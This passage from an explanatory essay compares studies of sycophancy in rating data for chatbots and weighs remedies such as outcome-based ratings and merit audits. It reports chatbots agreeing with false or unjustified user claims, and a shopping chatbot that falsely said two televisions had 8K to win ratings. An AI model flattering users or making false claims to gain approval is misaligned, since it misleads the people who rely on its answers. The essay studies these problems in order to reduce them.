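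Their main measure is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In the rest, the two replies were equally agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
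|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The gaps are often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. Raters also seem to dislike being contradicted without good reason. In Chatbot Arena, preferred replies were 2.0 points more likely than rejected ones to agree wrongly with the user, and 4.1 points less likely to challenge the user wrongly.

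The exception is the +23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. This figure may be imprecise, because the researchers report any category with more than 100 comparisons, and one that small would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. Still, a person who has just described how they treated a friend and then votes on whether they were right is in much the same position as the people in quarrels who rated approving chatbots higher.

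There are two other reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. When the researchers had two more language models repeat the labelling, any two of the three gave the same label for whether a reply's agreement was inappropriate only 71 to 78% of the time, though the labels from all three showed positive overall gaps in every dataset. Three of the researchers had also helped build Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best.

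The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Both find that raters in HH-RLHF lean towards agreement, but Sharma and colleagues didn't separate deserved agreement from undeserved. The dispute is over whether such data would make a model sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, so they can't rule this out, and they point to a way even sensible ratings could cause sycophancy.

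Suppose 80% of users' claims are true, and raters prefer responses that endorse them by a lead of 0.5. The other 20% are false, and raters prefer responses that correct them by the same lead. The raters are right in both cases, but endorsement wins about 57% of the time overall. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will therefore give endorsement a lead of about 0.3 everywhere, and training will increase agreement with false claims too. The size of this effect depends on how well the reward model can distinguish them, so better raters alone would not fix the problem.

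### A judge told to value supportiveness

A company might replace human raters with a language model to keep raters' moods out of the ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when such a judge is told to reward a value that sounds worthy. They started with 3,602 values and picked 20 that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For each one, they had another model write two sets of marking instructions, one favouring the value and one favouring its opposite. They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the judge's marks.

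After 1,000 training steps, the copies whose judge favoured the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those whose judge favoured its opposite and 37.9% for those whose judge had neutral instructions. The gap between favouring a value and favouring its opposite was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew steadily from 0.34 points after ten steps, which is consistent with training amplifying a small initial difference.

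The instructions for supportiveness explain much of this result, because they told the judge to reward replies that "validate their views" and penalise those that "challenge the user's position". The request for these instructions had not mentioned sycophancy, but the model that wrote them defined support as endorsement and left out acknowledgement. A judge with better instructions could presumably reward reply B to the worker, which is kind but doesn't endorse the plan.

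The researchers chose values that were likely to cause trouble, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

Sycophancy also has causes that better ratings would not remove. When the same researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average, without any further training.

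### Five ways to collect better ratings

The main proposals address different distortions, so a company can't simply pick the best one.

| Remedy | What it can remove | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking what caused the rater's mood | Bad moods with an outside cause | Overcorrection | Small experiments on life satisfaction |
| Raters who are not the person addressed | Shared misconceptions, the pleasure of being flattered | Less knowledge of what the person needed | Indirect comparisons between datasets |
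| Ratings after a delay or with outcomes shown | False hopes that the reply created | Slow or simulated feedback | An experiment with 200 people |
| Separate scores for comfort and soundness | Comfort that hides bad advice | More raters, and a decision about weights | People's ability to rate the two apart |
| Audits against the merit of the claim | Undeserved agreement | Somebody has to judge the claim | Audits of three datasets |

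### Asking about mood

The first and cheapest remedy is for a company to ask raters, at the start of a session, how they feel and what might have caused it. In the small experiments with the weather and the strange room, such a reminder corrected for bad moods but not good ones.

The question would help most with thumbs and star ratings, since the effects of many moods cancel out when a rater compares two replies. It would do little about flattery, because the pleasure of a compliment comes from the reply itself.

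Raters under long-term strain may not notice that their preferences have changed, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for indirect signs. A company could use timestamps to track each rater's working hours and breaks, and count how many of their recent prompts dealt with distressing subjects. If a rater's preference for unconditional comfort rises as these signs of strain increase, strain may be the cause, but the later prompts may also have called for more comfort. Outsiders usually can't make these checks because few public datasets reliably identify the rater.

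### Raters who are not the person addressed

People who state a mistaken belief and then rate the replies tend to favour replies that repeat it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who didn't write the prompts would reward sycophancy less. Suppose one person in five believes a certain myth. Believers choose the reply that endorses it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 25% of the time. If the believers who wrote the prompts also rate the replies, the endorsing reply wins 80% of comparisons, compared with 36% if raters are drawn from the whole public.

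Nobody has tested the conjecture directly. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits it, because voters there judge replies to their own messages. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests, the gap was only 3.4 points. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, including the models that wrote the replies.

Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers judge replies to other people's misconceptions. The crowdworkers, who had no internet access, still had trouble with the harder ones. Using raters from outside the conversation doesn't help if they don't know the answer. These raters may also favour the reply that seems kinder to the user, even when they don't share the user's belief. And they bring their own reactions, such as the envy some people feel when they see someone else complimented.

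The practical drawbacks are also considerable. Somebody has to pay the raters, and users may not want strangers to read what they wrote about private matters such as their marriages.

### Showing raters the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present the strongest experimental evidence for any of these remedies in *RLHS*. They think immediate ratings go wrong because the rater has to predict the outcome, and the reply can influence that prediction. They propose showing the rater the outcome before asking for the rating.

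They tested this with a shopping chatbot. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. They trained one version on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as the customer discovering that the new television doesn't have 8K. Language models played the customers and raters during training. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the purchases got worse. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K when neither did.

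The researchers then recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in these two ways. At the end of the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the one trained with hindsight. After buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

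Simulated outcomes can help because a chatbot that exaggerates can make a rater expect a good result but can't change what the simulation will show, provided the simulator doesn't see the conversation. Exaggerating therefore doesn't raise the chatbot's rating.

The method suits shopping because the outcome is a simple fact, such as whether a television has 8K. The consequences of resigning from a job unfold over years, and Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture such cases. If the simulator overestimates how badly things go for people who leave their jobs, training will make the chatbot too cautious, and raters won't be able to tell.

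Luck also affects outcomes. Suppose waiting a week turns out well for 80% of workers, and resigning tonight turns out well for 30%. If a rater sees one independent outcome for each piece of advice, waiting looks better in 56% of comparisons, resigning looks better in 6%, and the rest are ties. Sound advice can therefore get a low rating in a single case, but across thousands of ratings it would still rank higher by a wide margin.

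Companies could instead track outcomes for real people. Anderson and colleagues want to measure regret, progress towards a person's goals, and similar outcomes over weeks or longer. They acknowledge that such feedback is sparse and noisy, and that it is hard to tell which of many replies caused an outcome. A company that earns more when people keep chatting also has little reason to reward a reply that solves their problem and ends the conversation.

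Delaying a rating helps less when the rater learns nothing new in the meantime. Anger cools, but people also forget why they distrusted a compliment, as happened with the shop's flattering leaflet. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is better than a thumbs-up after one reply, but people can stay satisfied for a long time with advice whose faults they never discover.

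### Separate scores for comfort and soundness

A company could ask the worker who lost the promotion whether the reply acknowledged their feelings, and ask a careers adviser whether its advice was sound, so that the worker's relief can't raise the rating for the advice.

The company still has to combine the scores for training. If it averages them, a high score for comfort can make up for terrible advice, so a minimum score for soundness may work better. In the earlier example, A scored 2 out of 10 for soundness, while B and C scored 8. If a reply needs at least 5, A drops out and B beats C on acknowledgement. The company has to set the minimum, but it doesn't have to decide how many points of comfort are worth one point of soundness.

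People can give such separate scores to some extent. In the four-week trial of friendly chatbots, participants found the friendlier versions more engaging but no more helpful. One good impression can still affect every score, as seems to happen when clients rate their therapists. This is a reason to use a different rater for each question. The evidence concerns only ratings, since none of these experiments trained a chatbot on the separate scores.

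The result for supportiveness also suggests that the questions need careful wording. If the first question were "Was the reply supportive?", many raters might count agreement as support. "Did the reply recognise how you felt?" is safer, though a flattered rater could still answer it generously.

### Checking agreement against the merit of the claim

How often a chatbot agrees with people is a poor measure of whether it was right to agree. Naveed and Fain report that GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one set of opinion questions. When they told it to put accuracy first, the rate fell to 54.8%. The drop is strong evidence that the model was leaning towards its users, but it doesn't show which answers were wrong.

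In an audit like Bhattacharjee and colleagues', the first step is to label whether the claim has merit. If raters reward agreement with invalid moral claims, the company can give those comparisons less weight or collect better ones, and leave deserved agreement alone. In one of their examples, a tenant's daughter became ill after the landlord ignored black mould for six months, and the tenant plans to destroy the landlord's ratings using multiple accounts. The good reply says "your anger makes sense", then distinguishes an honest review from fake ones. It would pass the audit because it acknowledges the anger without endorsing the fraud.

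Shapira and colleagues propose a correction during training instead. They subtract a penalty from the reward of every reply that endorses a false belief, and set it just high enough to stop endorsement from growing:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative.

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of endorsing and correcting replies. In the first example, with β = 10 and weights of 3.32 and 1, the penalty is 0.12. That cancels the raters' bias and keeps endorsement at 20%. The researchers prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing endorsement from growing, but they haven't tested it in training. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

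Both methods require somebody to decide which beliefs are false, and the penalty also needs a program that can recognise endorsement. Endorsement is hard to spot when a reply endorses a belief by leaving out the objections. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to advice, taste or values when there is no reference answer.

When there is no answer key, a company can still check whether a model is consistent. If a model changes its verdict to suit the listener, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, even if nobody knows which. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes a method in which a model first judges a post whose writer won't receive the judgment, then answers the same post as if the writer had sent it directly. Another model labels the position each answer takes, ignoring tone and empathy. Naveed and Fain used pairs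 of stories that tell the same quarrel from opposite sides, and measured how often a model found both narrators blameless.

### What the remedies would do to a comforting reply

Some of these remedies would discard the feeling that a supportive reply is meant to produce. The man who wrote to a chatbot after his father's funeral felt calmer and felt that it had understood what his father was like. Suppose he had also seen a reply that correctly listed three bereavement services, and had preferred the first one.

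If the company asked him to set aside his mood before rating, it would be asking him to ignore his grief, which was the reason for the conversation. That request makes sense for a paid annotator who slept badly. Even a narrower question about outside causes of his mood would be hard for him to answer, since his father may be the reason he slept badly.

Replacing him with a separate rater would lose even more. That rater could confirm that the first reply contained nothing false, but could only guess whether it had comforted him. They might also prefer the list of services because it looks more useful.

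A rating a month later would be less reliable because his memory of that night would have faded. Asking him then how things went with his brother would still be useful, as long as the answer is added to the first rating and doesn't replace it. Simulated outcomes would help little here, since no later event could show that he wasn't calmer that evening.

With separate scores, the company would keep his approval as a record that he felt comforted, and leave the soundness score blank because the reply gave no advice. If the chatbot had told him to cut off his brother, the soundness score would matter a great deal.

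An audit would also do no harm if it treated his memories of his father as personal experience. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label claims that seem grounded in reality but that no outsider can verify, and distinguish them from delusions. A cruder audit that penalised every sign of agreement would teach the chatbot to avoid sentences such as "He sounds like a good father."
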